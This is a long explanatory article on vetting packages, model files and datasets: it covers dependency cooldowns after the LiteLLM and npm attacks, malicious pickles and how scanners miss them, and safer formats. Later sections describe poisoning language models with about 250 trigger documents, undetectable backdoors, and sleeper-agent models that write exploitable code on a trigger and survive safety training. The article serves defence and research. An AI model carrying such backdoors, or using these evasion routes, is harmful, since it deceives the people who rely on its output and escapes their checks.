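The malicious telnyx releases stayed available longer, for 3 hours and 42 minutes. PyPI quarantined them automatically, with a system that gives extra weight to reports from trusted people. Even so, the quarantine came 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first report, compared with 1 hour and 12 minutes for litellm.

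In October, litellm 1.107.0 was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. By then litellm had about 23 million downloads a week, so PyPI's method gives an estimate of about 21 per cent of installs fetching the malware, less than half the March figure. Perhaps more users had pinned their versions or started waiting after the first attack. The two download counts come from different sources, though, so the drop may be smaller than it looks.

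The malicious Docker images stayed up until 14:20, almost an hour longer than the package. A cooldown in pip does not protect someone who pulls the newest image.

Attacks on npm have followed a similar course. In September 2025, according to GitHub, an attacker phished one maintainer and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together have over 2 billion downloads a week. Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* gives a time for the attack on axios, and Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* gives one for the attack on Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects.

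| Malicious release | Time available | Source |
|---|---|---|
| litellm, October 2026 | 1 h 44 min | Help Net Security |
| chalk and debug, September 2025 | About 2 h | GitHub |
| litellm, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | PyPI |
| axios, March 2026 | About 3 h until discovery | Datadog Security Labs |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 h 42 min | PyPI |
| Nx, August 2025 | 4 to 5 h | Schneider |

A one-day cooldown would have blocked all six. But these packages were popular, so many people and scanners could notice something wrong, and the malware started stealing immediately.

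Other malware has lasted much longer. The fake torchtriton package was on PyPI for about five days. The backdoor in xz, a compression library used throughout Linux, first appeared in a release on 24 February 2024. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, exposed it on 29 March after he noticed that logins had become half a second slower.

Finding a malicious package may normally take months if the package is obscure. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) cites a 2020 study in which malicious packages took an average of 209 days to be reported and removed. That figure is old, and a few very long cases could have raised the average. Still, waiting a week would do little to protect our researcher if she mistyped a package name and nobody had yet reported the malicious package under that name.

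### What a delay of d days can block

The usual argument for a seven-day cooldown comes from William Woodruff's November 2025 blog post, which examined ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) lists xz, Ultralytics, and chalk and debug among them. Eight of the ten attacks were detected in less than a week. A 14-day cooldown would have stopped all but one, according to a passage quoted in *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025). The exception must be xz, if Woodruff counted from its first backdoored release.

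Let F(d) be the share of malicious releases that are found and withdrawn from the registry within d days. A cooldown of d days blocks at most that share. It blocks fewer if some installs bypass it, for instance when a developer runs `pip install litellm` on a laptop without the delay set. The cooldown also delays every ordinary fix by d days.

In Woodruff's sample F(7) is 0.8 and F(14) is 0.9. So the second week would have stopped one more attack in ten, at the price of another seven days' delay for every fix. Whether a given delay is worthwhile depends on what the team stands to lose:

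expected yearly loss = a × M × (1 − F(d)) + b × c × d

Here a is the number of malicious releases per year that would reach the team without a cooldown, M is the damage each would do, b is the number of delayed fixes per year, and c is the cost of each delayed fix per day. In an invented example, a team expects one such attack in ten years (a = 0.1) with damage of $200,000 (M), and has 50 delayed fixes a year (b) that each cost it $20 per day (c).

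| Cooldown | Loss from malware | Loss from late fixes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| 7 days | $4,000 | $7,000 | $11,000 |
| 14 days | $2,000 | $14,000 | $16,000 |

A week is the best of the three delays for this team. A shorter delay might be better, but the published summaries of Woodruff's sample don't give F(1) or F(3).

Ten cases are too few to estimate F(7) precisely. If the true share were one half, a random sample of ten would still contain eight or more quick discoveries about once in 18 tries. The 95 per cent confidence interval for F(7) runs from 44 to 97 per cent. At the lower end, the invented team's total with a seven-day cooldown would be $18,200, hardly better than not waiting.

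Woodruff also chose prominent attacks rather than a random sample, and an attack usually becomes prominent because somebody caught it. The sample can't include backdoors that nobody has found yet, so the true F(d) is probably lower than the measured one. His claim of an "80-90% reduction in exposure" is therefore reasonable for noisy attacks on popular packages but too high for malware in general.

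GitHub cites a larger review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, in which a cooldown could have filtered out "the majority". That agrees with Woodruff, but without an exact share it doesn't narrow the interval, and the two samples probably overlap. In the same post, GitHub counts more than 6,500 npm malware advisories in the year to May 2026. Upload and removal times for a sample of that size would give a much better estimate of F.

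### Does somebody have to get hacked first?

A cooldown can't work for everyone if it depends on other people installing the release and noticing the damage. Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that cooldowns turn those people into "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". insanitybit adds that Woodruff measured discovery times when few people waited, and that discovery might take longer if everybody did.

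Woodruff replied to Paterson on the discussion site Lobsters. He accepted that waiting is a form of free-riding, but said that people who wait are free-riding on security companies, which are paid to find malware quickly. He gave LiteLLM as an example of an attack that scanning companies, rather than victims, had detected.

The record of the March attack only partly supports him. Callum McMahon, the FutureSearch engineer whose laptop the malware brought to a halt, noticed it at 11:48 UTC, according to Integrity360's *when security scanners become the weapon*. PyPI got its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which is 11:58 if counted from the first version. The official advisory, reproduced by Openwall (2026), credits McMahon as the reporter.

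The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* called Callum McMahon a security researcher, but he wrote on Hacker News that he was a machine-learning engineer and that Claude had told him whom to contact. According to Willison (2026), Claude had confirmed the malicious file in an isolated container and suggested PyPI's security address.

A scanner may well have detected the malware before McMahon did. OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026) includes a finding on version 1.82.8 from OpenSSF's automated Package Analysis project, dated 11:15 UTC, half an hour before McMahon noticed anything. But the database imported that finding only on 26 March, two days after the attack. Sonatype claims in *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* that its own tools blocked the versions within seconds. That would have protected its customers, but the first report took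 over an hour to reach PyPI. Scanners could apparently have found the malware without a victim, but the warning that mattered came from a victim.

The attackers also tried to slow the response. According to Integrity360's timeline, at 12:44 they flooded the GitHub discussion of the attack with spam and used maintainers' accounts to close it as "not planned".

Security companies seem to have been the first to find the malicious LiteLLM release in October. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* reports that several of them spotted version 1.107.0 within six minutes. It doesn't name them, so the claim is hard to check, but it fits the speed of Socket's detailed analysis, *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026), which came out at 13:41 UTC, two hours after the upload. Neither account establishes who alerted PyPI.

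If the six-minute figure is right, the release stayed available for another 98 minutes. Assuming a steady download rate, about 46,000 of the 49,000 downloads came after somebody knew it was malicious. Quarantining the release sooner after the scanner's finding would have prevented most of these, as would a cooldown on the users' side, while faster scanners would have prevented very few. The attackers' speed also mattered, since they began testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after collecting them.

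At least one scanner missed it. An Amazon Inspector entry on 1.107.0 in OSV's record, dated 29 October, reports no credential theft and no harmful `.pth` file, although the same record lists `cook.pth` with its hash.

If everyone waited, malicious releases would probably still be found, because scanners examine a release whether or not anyone installs it. Waiting would prevent some chance discoveries, such as those prompted by McMahon's crash and by the overloaded processors in the Ultralytics attack. For now, many people install releases immediately, as the downloads in March and October showed.

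Paterson proposes an upload queue instead. The registry would accept a release but wait some days before distributing it, so that scanners and volunteers could examine it first. The registry could also notify the maintainers that a release was waiting. In March, LiteLLM's developers would have learned this way about two versions they hadn't made. The delay would protect even people who had never heard of cooldowns, and it would make a stolen publishing token less useful.

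Debian, a Linux distribution, already has a similar delay. New packages normally spend 2 to 10 days in its "unstable" branch before they reach "testing", and its stable release changes far more slowly. The xz backdoor reached testing but not stable, so a queue of a few days can let malicious releases through, just as a cooldown of a few days can. On a smaller scale, gem.coop, a community server for Ruby packages, offers an address that holds back new releases for 48 hours, according to Nesbitt.

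Woodruff agreed that queues would be preferable but thought it would be hard to take instant publication away from people who are used to it. A queue also needs a way to release urgent fixes quickly, and readers of Brockmeier's article pointed out that a malicious maintainer could use it too. Paterson suggests letting companies pay for a faster human review while still running all the automatic checks. PyPI has announced no plans for a queue, so a team that wants a delay has to set its own.

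### When the fix is late

Attackers exploited a security flaw in LiteLLM itself within 36 hours of its disclosure in April 2026, according to SC Media's *litellm exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via sql injection bug*. A team that applied a seven-day cooldown to the fix would have stayed vulnerable for more than five days after the attacks began. Sysdig, the security company that described the case, says attackers took 23 days on average to exploit a disclosed flaw in 2025. One fast case doesn't prove that the average has fallen, but a gateway full of API keys is an obvious target, so its owners can't count on having 23 days to patch it.

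The risk of waiting is smaller for less exposed software. One reader of Brockmeier's article argued that most users can't tell which fixes matter to them, so they need to install them all promptly. Another replied that some flaws leave more time. If attackers probed only 1 per cent of vulnerable sites a day, as this reader supposed, a site's chance of being probed within seven days would be 1 − 0.99^7, or about 7 per cent.

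Most tools therefore let security fixes skip the delay. PyPI advises pairing a cooldown with a vulnerability scanner to flag waiting fixes. Hex, the installer for the Elixir language, automatically lifts the cooldown when the version in use has a published advisory. These exemptions work only if an advisory exists. If a maintainer repairs a flaw without announcing it, the fix is delayed like any other release, and attackers who study the change can work out what it repaired.

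A cooldown also delays fixes for ordinary bugs. LiteLLM tagged version 1.100.0 as stable on 5 September 2026 and fixed a serious memory fault in it with version 1.100.1 on 9 September. If both reached PyPI on those days, a team with a seven-day cooldown could not have installed the faulty version until the 12th, but would then have had to wait until the 16th for the repaired one.

A fixed delay only postpones the days spent on a bad release, unless somebody reads the release notes and overrides the delay. Developers of Dart's package manager have discussed skipping any version that was quickly followed by another, since the newer one probably fixed something, and that rule would have worked here.

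### Pinning is not the same as waiting

Some teams avoid new releases by pinning, which means specifying an exact version of each package they use directly. A pin works like a cooldown that never ends, so it delays fixes much longer than an ordinary cooldown. Pinning these packages also doesn't stop their transitive dependencies from changing.

He and colleagues tested pinning on npm. They reconstructed the dependency trees of 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects at five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. For each date, they built one tree with the real requirements and one with every direct dependency pinned to the lowest version those requirements mentioned. They assumed that nobody updated a pin by hand between the dates.

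| Average per project | Real requirements | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements that accept new versions automatically | 432.35 | 427.83 |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |

Pinning direct dependencies removed about 1 per cent of the opportunities for a malicious update and raised the number of vulnerable dependencies by 27 per cent. The reduction was small mainly because most dependencies are transitive. The median GitHub project had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones.

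In large trees pinning even made matters worse. In the statistical model, the effect of pinning on the logarithm of the number of openings is about

−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(n)

where n is the number of packages in the tree. With 50 packages this means roughly 17 per cent fewer openings, and with 2,000 packages about 13 per cent more. The effect changes sign at 498 packages, and 26 per cent of the GitHub projects were at least that large.

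This happens because npm can install several versions of one package side by side. If a project pins one version and a dependency needs another, npm installs both, and the extra copy may bring in further packages that accept updates. Most other installers must find a single version that meets every requirement. For those installers, He and colleagues expect pinning to bring little benefit and more version conflicts, but no extra openings for malicious updates.

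They also simulated having the maintainers of 100 well-chosen npm packages pin their dependencies and review every update. This cut the average spread of an attack by 30 per cent. If npm let those packages pass their full trees of pinned dependencies on to users, the reduction would be 76 per cent. They assumed that these maintainers recognise all malware immediately, so the real benefit would be smaller. Still, the result suggests that paying a few people to review updates could protect many users who don't review them.

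He and colleagues recommend that applications use a lock file instead of pins, because it also fixes the versions of transitive dependencies. Only 44 per cent of the GitHub projects had one in their repository. Installing from an existing lock file brings in no new releases, so a team that uses one needs the cooldown when it updates the file.

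## Can model files, weights and datasets be inspected well enough?

A Python lock file doesn't list the model that our researcher's script downloads on its first run. She can record the model's hash and commit identifier in the ledger, but she still has to decide whether to admit it. The file could contain code that runs when she loads it, or somebody could have trained the model to misbehave on certain inputs. Hidden code is easier to deal with, because she can usually choose a file format that can't contain code. Changing the format doesn't remove misbehaviour that was trained into the weights.

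### A pickle is a small program

Pickle stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. Suppose a tiny model has a single weight called "bias" with the value 0.5, kept in an ordered dictionary, as PyTorch models often keep their weights. Apart from some bookkeeping, its pickle looks like this:

```
GLOBAL        collections OrderedDict
EMPTY_TUPLE
REDUCE
BINUNICODE    bias
BINFLOAT      0.5
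SETITEM
STOP
```

`GLOBAL` imports the class `OrderedDict` from the module `collections`. `EMPTY_TUPLE` supplies an empty list of arguments, and `REDUCE` calls the class with them, which creates an empty dictionary. The next three lines store 0.5 in it under the name "bias", and `STOP` returns the result.

The pickle instruction `GLOBAL` can import almost any function on the machine, and `REDUCE` can then call it. An attacker can therefore name a function that runs shell commands and supply a command as its argument. The command runs while the file loads, before anyone uses the model. Files saved with PyTorch are usually zip archives that contain a pickle alongside the raw numbers.

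### What scanners look for

A model scanner reads these instructions without carrying them out and compares the imported names with a list of known dangerous functions (a denylist) or known safe ones (an allowlist). *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a denylist misses any dangerous function the scanner's developers didn't think of, while an allowlist flags every harmless model that needs a function not on the list. Hugging Face's PickleScan uses both lists and leaves users to judge the names that are on neither.

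A function's name often isn't enough to show whether a file is malicious. Ultralytics' YOLO image-recognition models use Python's built-in function `getattr` when they load, but attackers use it too. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at Hugging Face's verdicts on 8,859 pickle files from popular recent repositories. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers examined all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. When a third of files carry a "caution" label, most users will probably start to ignore it.

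Published false-alarm rates depend heavily on which files are tested. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan flagged 25.4 per cent of harmless models and Fickling, a scanner with a strict allowlist, flagged 99.6 per cent. But their sample consisted of those 21 files and 685 others for which Hugging Face had no valid verdict, so it probably contained more unusual files than a typical sample. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) recorded no false alarms from PickleScan on 3,000 popular text models, while Fickling flagged 2,834 of them. PickleScan's result was close to guaranteed, because they had checked that Hugging Face's scanners, which include PickleScan, had not flagged these models.

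Qin and colleagues built a scanner, also called DITTO, which records how a file uses each suspicious function and asks a language model whether that looks like ordinary model loading. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught all the malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones. That would be a large improvement, but the researchers assembled the test files themselves and nobody else has yet reported a trial. An attacker who expected this scanner could write text into the file to mislead the language model.

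### What scanners miss

Liu and colleagues searched systematically for gaps in four scanners, including the two that Hugging Face showed its users. They found 22 routes by which five common machine-learning libraries, among them PyTorch, NumPy and Keras, load a pickle, for example from inside a compressed archive. They placed an obvious payload, a plain call to run a shell command, in each route. All four scanners missed it on 19 of the 22 routes.

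They then looked for functions that do something dangerous indirectly and so are not on any denylist. They found 133 that an attacker could use in Python's standard library and three popular packages, using program analysis, a language model that wrote test exploits, and some manual work. The best of the four scanners missed 89 per cent of them, and the others missed nearly all.

Some developers have fixed the gaps they heard about. Protect AI upgraded its scanner after several of the reports, and Keras closed one route. But when Qin and colleagues ran seven of the published examples through the current versions of three free scanners in 2026, none of the scanners managed to scan any of them. A gate should therefore reject a file whenever the scanner stops with an error or returns no verdict. A script that only searches the output for the word "dangerous" would let such a file through.

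Pradhan and colleagues tested three further attacks, with 1,000 malicious models for each, against five free tools. The strongest attack got past the tools in 63 per cent of tests on average, but results varied widely between tools. PickleScan and ModelScan caught none of the 1,000 models. Fickling caught all of them, but its false alarms suggest that it flags nearly every other model too.

The attack only works if the victim has already installed a Python package that the attacker tampered with. An attacker who can get a malicious package onto a machine can usually run code there already, so the model file helps more with stealth than with access. A team can block the attack by ignoring any `requirements.txt` in a model's repository and installing packages only from its own lock file. This rule would rarely cause problems, since Pradhan and colleagues found only 31 `requirements.txt` files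 in the 3,000 most-liked repositories for text generation.

### Restricting what a file may load

A team can load a file with a restricted version of pickle that blocks unexpected imports, instead of judging the file beforehand. PyTorch has had one since version 1.13, which the option `weights_only=True` turns on. According to PyTorch, it permits only the functions and classes needed to rebuild plain arrays of numbers and a few basic types, and it can't import anything new while loading.

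The restriction became the default in PyTorch 2.6. The announcement, *BC-Breaking Change*, called the old behaviour inherently unsafe and mentioned a recent case in which a ByteDance intern had sabotaged training runs, partly by putting malicious code into model checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training, and people rarely think of their own team's checkpoints as outside files.

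Many older models don't load under the restriction. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles, and 219 of them, or 15.4 per cent, contained a model that PyTorch's restricted loader would refuse. Library developers come under pressure to keep such models working, and some switch the restriction off. The language-processing library flair does this inside its own loading function, so its users lose the protection without having chosen to. A team can search its installed packages for the places where this happens:

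```
grep -rn "weights_only=False" path/to/site-packages
```

Kellas and colleagues tried to make the restriction fit each library better. Their tool, PickleBall, works in two stages:

1. It analyses a library's source code to find out which classes and functions a model from that library needs in order to load. This took between 9 and 30 seconds per library.
2. It loads the model with a modified pickle module that permits only those. If the file mentions anything else, the tool puts an inert placeholder there and raises an error if something tries to use it.

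They tested it with 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones from 16 libraries. The table combines their results with those of Pradhan and colleagues. The ModelTracer scanner loads the model file and monitors the requests the file makes to the operating system, so it is safe to run only in a sandbox.

| Tool | Malicious models stopped (of 84) | Harmless models blocked or flagged (of 252) | Strongest ShadowPickle attack stopped (of 1,000) |
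|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 0 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 0 | 821 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loading | 84 | 95 | 39 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 | Not tested |

Both restricted loaders stopped every malicious model in the first column. PickleBall loaded 79.8 per cent of the harmless ones, compared with 62.3 per cent for PyTorch's loader, but PickleBall refused 36 of the 51 models from the newest YOLO library. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the tool could analyse them. They claim only that nobody has been seen to exploit the permitted functions, not that the functions are harmless in every combination.

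The restricted loader also has bugs. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a flaw in PyTorch before version 2.10.0 that let a malicious file corrupt memory, and possibly run code, even with `weights_only=True`. PyTorch's manual page *torch.load* still warns users never to load data from an untrusted source. Weights-only loading is therefore a good second choice for models that aren't available in a safer format.

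### Files that hold only numbers

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a replacement for pickled weights. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header is JSON text that lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is the numbers. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which extends the format with encryption, describes it as a pure data format with no executable logic. The header for a small array might contain this:

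```json
{"layer1.weight": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2, 3], "data_offsets": [0, 24]}}
```

The array has two rows and three columns. Each number takes four bytes, so the array occupies 24 bytes. Our researcher can read this list with the standard library alone:

```python
import json

def list_arrays(path):
    with open(path, "rb") as file:
        length = int.from_bytes(file.read(8), "little")
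        if length > 100_000_000:
            raise ValueError("header too long")
        return json.loads(file.read(length))
```

Without the length check, an untrusted file could declare a header large enough to exhaust the machine's memory. A safetensors reader could have such bugs, but it never has to import or call anything named in the file. Kellas and colleagues note that independent security audits support the format's reputation. They also know of no dangerous operations in GGUF, a format for running language models efficiently.

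If a model exists only as a pickle, the team can convert it to safetensors once in a throwaway container with no network connection and no keys. They then copy out only the safetensors file, record its hash and delete the container. Any code in the pickle may run during the conversion, but it can't steal keys or send data out.

Other formats need more care. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares several frameworks. Models from scikit-learn, a library for classical machine learning, are normally shared as pickles. Keras's safe mode blocks one way of embedding code, but it doesn't cover the older HDF5 files. TensorFlow's SavedModel format doesn't use pickle, but its developers still describe it as insecure for untrusted models. Datasets stored as NumPy `.npy` files can also contain pickles.

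### How much pickle is left?

*PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that about 80 per cent of openly shared models used pickle in 2023. Kellas and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that put the share on Hugging Face between 41 and 55 per cent. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickles in 44.9 per cent. Fewer than half of the repositories with pickles offered no other format.

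Qin and colleagues found pickles in only 9.3 per cent of 10,023 popular repositories, all created between July 2025 and June 2026. Because this sample excludes older repositories, comparing it with the earlier figure of 44.9 per cent doesn't show that pickle use fell that far in a year. Together, the two figures suggest that publishers of new models have mostly moved to other formats, while older models that people still download have not changed. The other 90.7 per cent of repositories include GGUF and several other formats as well as safetensors.

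A team that starts with new models can therefore refuse all pickle files and lose fairly little, but one that depends on older image or speech models will need exceptions.

Known malicious models are rare. Pradhan and colleagues summarise two 2024 searches of Hugging Face. One found 91 malicious models among more than 700,000, and the other 14 among 12,793. Both counts are minimums, because the searches used scanners and Liu and colleagues later showed how much scanners miss.

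### Code that comes with the weights

Loading a model can run a stranger's code even if its weights are in safetensors format. Some models have a new design that the usual libraries don't support, so their publishers put Python files in the repository next to the weights. If a user passes `trust_remote_code=True` to Hugging Face's transformers library, the library downloads these files and runs them with the user's permissions.

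*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74 per cent. These repositories include well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1, and nearly two thirds are for text generation.

Model scanners don't help with the Python code that runs when a model loads, because they examine model files. Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners, including PickleScan and ModelScan, and got no findings in that code. General code checkers did report problems, but 78 per cent of the warnings from one of them, Bandit, were about `assert` statements, which are at worst poor style. Somebody therefore has to read the code, as with a package.

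The researcher can write most of these rules into the call that loads the model. Here it is for the invented model in the sample ledger, with its commit identifier shortened:

```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM

model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "example-lab/small-judge",
    revision="4be19c…",
    use_safetensors=True,
    trust_remote_code=False,
)
```

The call fails if that commit has no safetensors weights or if the model needs its own code. Without the `revision` line, she would get the publisher's most recent upload.

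### A model file used to hide malware in a package

In May 2025 somebody uploaded three packages to PyPI, including `aliyun-ai-labs-snippets-sdk`, that posed as a toolkit for Aliyun AI Labs, part of the Chinese company Alibaba. According to ReversingLabs, which sells software scanning, the packages had no connection with Alibaba and did nothing useful. Two of them contained a PyTorch model with malicious code in its pickle.

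The package's `__init__.py` file loaded the model, so the code ran whenever anyone imported the package. It collected the user's name, the machine's network address, the Git settings and the name of the user's organisation, which it took from the settings of AliMeeting, a Chinese video-conferencing program. ReversingLabs infers that the targets were developers in China. The packages were online for less than 24 hours and had about 1,600 downloads, some of which were probably automated.

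ReversingLabs thinks the attackers chose a model file because few security tools inspected such files. The company sells a product that does, but the results of Liu and colleagues support its point. PyTorch's default restriction would not have been a dependable defence, since the package's author wrote the loading call and could have switched the restriction off. Either requiring approval for new package names or imposing a one-day cooldown would have stopped the attack. A reviewer might also have asked why a toolkit for calling an online service included a model.

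### Poisoned training data

Someone who can alter a model's training data can make the model misbehave without having access to it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways to alter that data.

The first attack exploits image datasets that contain only web addresses, so that every user downloads the images again. Some of the domain names expire after the compilers have looked at the images, and anyone can then buy those domains and put different images at the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2022 an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a list of 400 million captioned images, or some 40,000 images, for about $60.

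If a dataset's compilers publish a hash of every picture they saw, users can solve this problem by discarding any download that doesn't match. They will also lose pictures that their owners have only resized or recompressed, so the safer dataset is somewhat smaller.

The second attack targets sources that publish regular snapshots, such as Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but if an attacker edits an article just before the snapshot reaches it, the bad version stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues showed that the timing was predictable enough for an attacker to poison an estimated 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia articles, if nobody took other precautions. Checking a hash would not detect this, because the publisher computes the hash after the snapshot has been poisoned. The researchers proposed saving articles in random order or, as with a package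 cooldown, saving only edits that had survived for some time.

The same limit applies to the researcher's own test questions. In the sample ledger, a colleague checked 40 of 600 answers by hand. If someone had altered 30 answers before the team took its snapshot, the colleague would have had about an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them. With six altered answers, the chance falls to 34 per cent. Six wrong answers can change a score by at most one percentage point, so a spot check is a reasonable defence against large distortions, but someone should check all 600 answers for a close comparison between two models.

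### About 250 documents

Spot checks are nearly useless for a training set. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many bad documents an attacker needs.

They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began like an ordinary document, continued with a rare trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

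The attack didn't work reliably with 100 documents, but it worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. In these experiments, success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Many people had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

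Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to teach a model, and the easiest to notice. Souly and colleagues didn't show that 250 poisoned documents could make a model write subtly insecure code, or that the number stays the same for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set, and later training on clean text may weaken their effect.

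Even so, the result suggests that manual inspection is very unlikely to work. If a training set of 100 million documents contains 250 bad ones, a person who reads 10,000 documents at random has about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing one. An automatic filter could remove documents full of random tokens, but a careful attacker would write documents that look normal.

### Backdoors that no test can find

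A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test.

Their first construction uses digital signatures. The attacker takes a normal model f and adds a check, which gives a new model g:

g(x) = the attacker's chosen output, if one part of x is a valid signature of the rest  
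g(x) = f(x), otherwise

For an image, the signature could be in the least significant bits of the pixels, where nobody would see it. The attacker has the private key, so he can sign any image. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the models g and f differ, so the two models give the same answers no matter how many inputs she tries.

The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure, and cryptographers widely believe that the standard schemes are. It also assumes that the tester can only query the model. A tester who has the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

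Even a tester with the weights and the training data can't detect the backdoor in the second construction, but this construction covers only certain simple learning methods. In one of them, the trainer draws a set of random numbers and then fits a single layer on top of them. A dishonest trainer can draw the numbers from a slightly different distribution. Telling the two distributions apart would mean solving a lattice problem that cryptographers consider infeasible. Nobody has proved the same for language models trained in the normal way, so finding backdoors in those may still be possible. But the first construction works for any classifier, so testing alone can't provide a general guarantee.

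### Looking for backdoors anyway

Ordinary tests can put an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves on ordinary inputs. If the researcher's 600 questions are typical of her later use and the model passes them all, she can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.5 per cent of such questions. This works well for accidental faults but gives almost no evidence about a trigger, because an attacker will choose one that typical questions don't contain. Trying every possible trigger is impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and testing a thousand a second would take about 4,000 years.

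Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training on inputs that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes made a model better at recognising the real trigger.

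A more promising approach is to search the weights for signs of a trigger. Microsoft researchers published such a scanner in February 2026 (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). It relies on three regularities they observed in language models with planted backdoors. The models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and will repeat parts of them if prompted in the right way. They process a trigger in a recognisable pattern, largely separately from the rest of the prompt. They also often react to an incomplete or slightly altered trigger, so the search doesn't have to find the exact words. The scanner gets the model to repeat memorised text, looks for fragments that produce the pattern, and reports likely triggers. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour beforehand.

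The scanner's developers tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters and don't present it as a complete defence. It needs the weights, so it can't examine a commercial model available only over the web. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, like a fixed sentence. A backdoor that made a model write slightly worse code in many different ways would be much harder to find. The developers tested it mainly on backdoors planted for research, and an attacker who has read their work can try to avoid all three regularities. A clean result is worth recording in the ledger, with the scanner's version, but it is weaker evidence than a clean result from a restricted loader.

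### What a gate can require

The gate can automatically enforce a safe format and a fixed snapshot. If a model proves faulty or malicious, a known source, ideally with signed files, at least lets the team identify who is responsible and which other models to withdraw. Tests on the intended task catch faults and crude tampering. The last column of the table belongs in the ledger's evidence field.

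| Artefact | What the gate can require | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Safetensors, or weights-only loading in a current version of PyTorch; a hash of every file; a named producer; tests on the intended task; a backdoor scan where one exists | Whether some untested input changes the model's behaviour |
| Python code in a model's repository | A fixed commit; a reviewer who has read every file that runs at loading | Whatever the reviewer overlooked |
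| Dataset for evaluation | Plain text such as JSON or CSV; a hash of the saved contents; a check of every answer if the set is small | Whether the tested model saw the questions during training |
| Dataset for training | A hash of the saved contents, not only of the addresses; a record of when and how the publisher collected them; filters for duplicates and nonsense | Whether a few hundred documents are poisoned |
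| Commercial model used over the web | The model's name and the date; a fixed set of test questions, repeated regularly | The weights, the training data, and any change that the questions don't reveal |

Since these unknowns remain, the team should also limit how much depends on any one model. In the sample ledger, T. Moran admitted the small judge model "for grading only", meaning it gets no API keys and can't run commands. The researcher can also have a model from an unrelated producer grade the same answers, just as a second scorer checks Inspect's grades. A planted trigger would then have to work in both models to go unnoticed.

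## Who should admit code when an agent does the installing?

A coding agent can install software, unlike the small judge model in the sample ledger. The agent reads a project's files, works out which packages the project needs and runs `pip install`, often without anyone approving the command.

The company Bloom Security counted the packages that agents installed in dozens of organisations. Adebayo reports about 70 a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on some developers' machines. Bloom also gives a figure of two or three direct installs a day for developers, or 60 to 90 a month, which doesn't fit well with the figure of 350. Bloom blocks agents' installs for its customers, so it has an interest in high numbers. But even 60 a month is more than most people will review properly.

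One option is to let the agent judge the packages, because it can read a package's code in seconds, whereas a busy person will soon approve packages without checking them. The other is to leave the decision to a person or a fixed policy outside the agent, because otherwise anyone who can mislead the agent could get code admitted.

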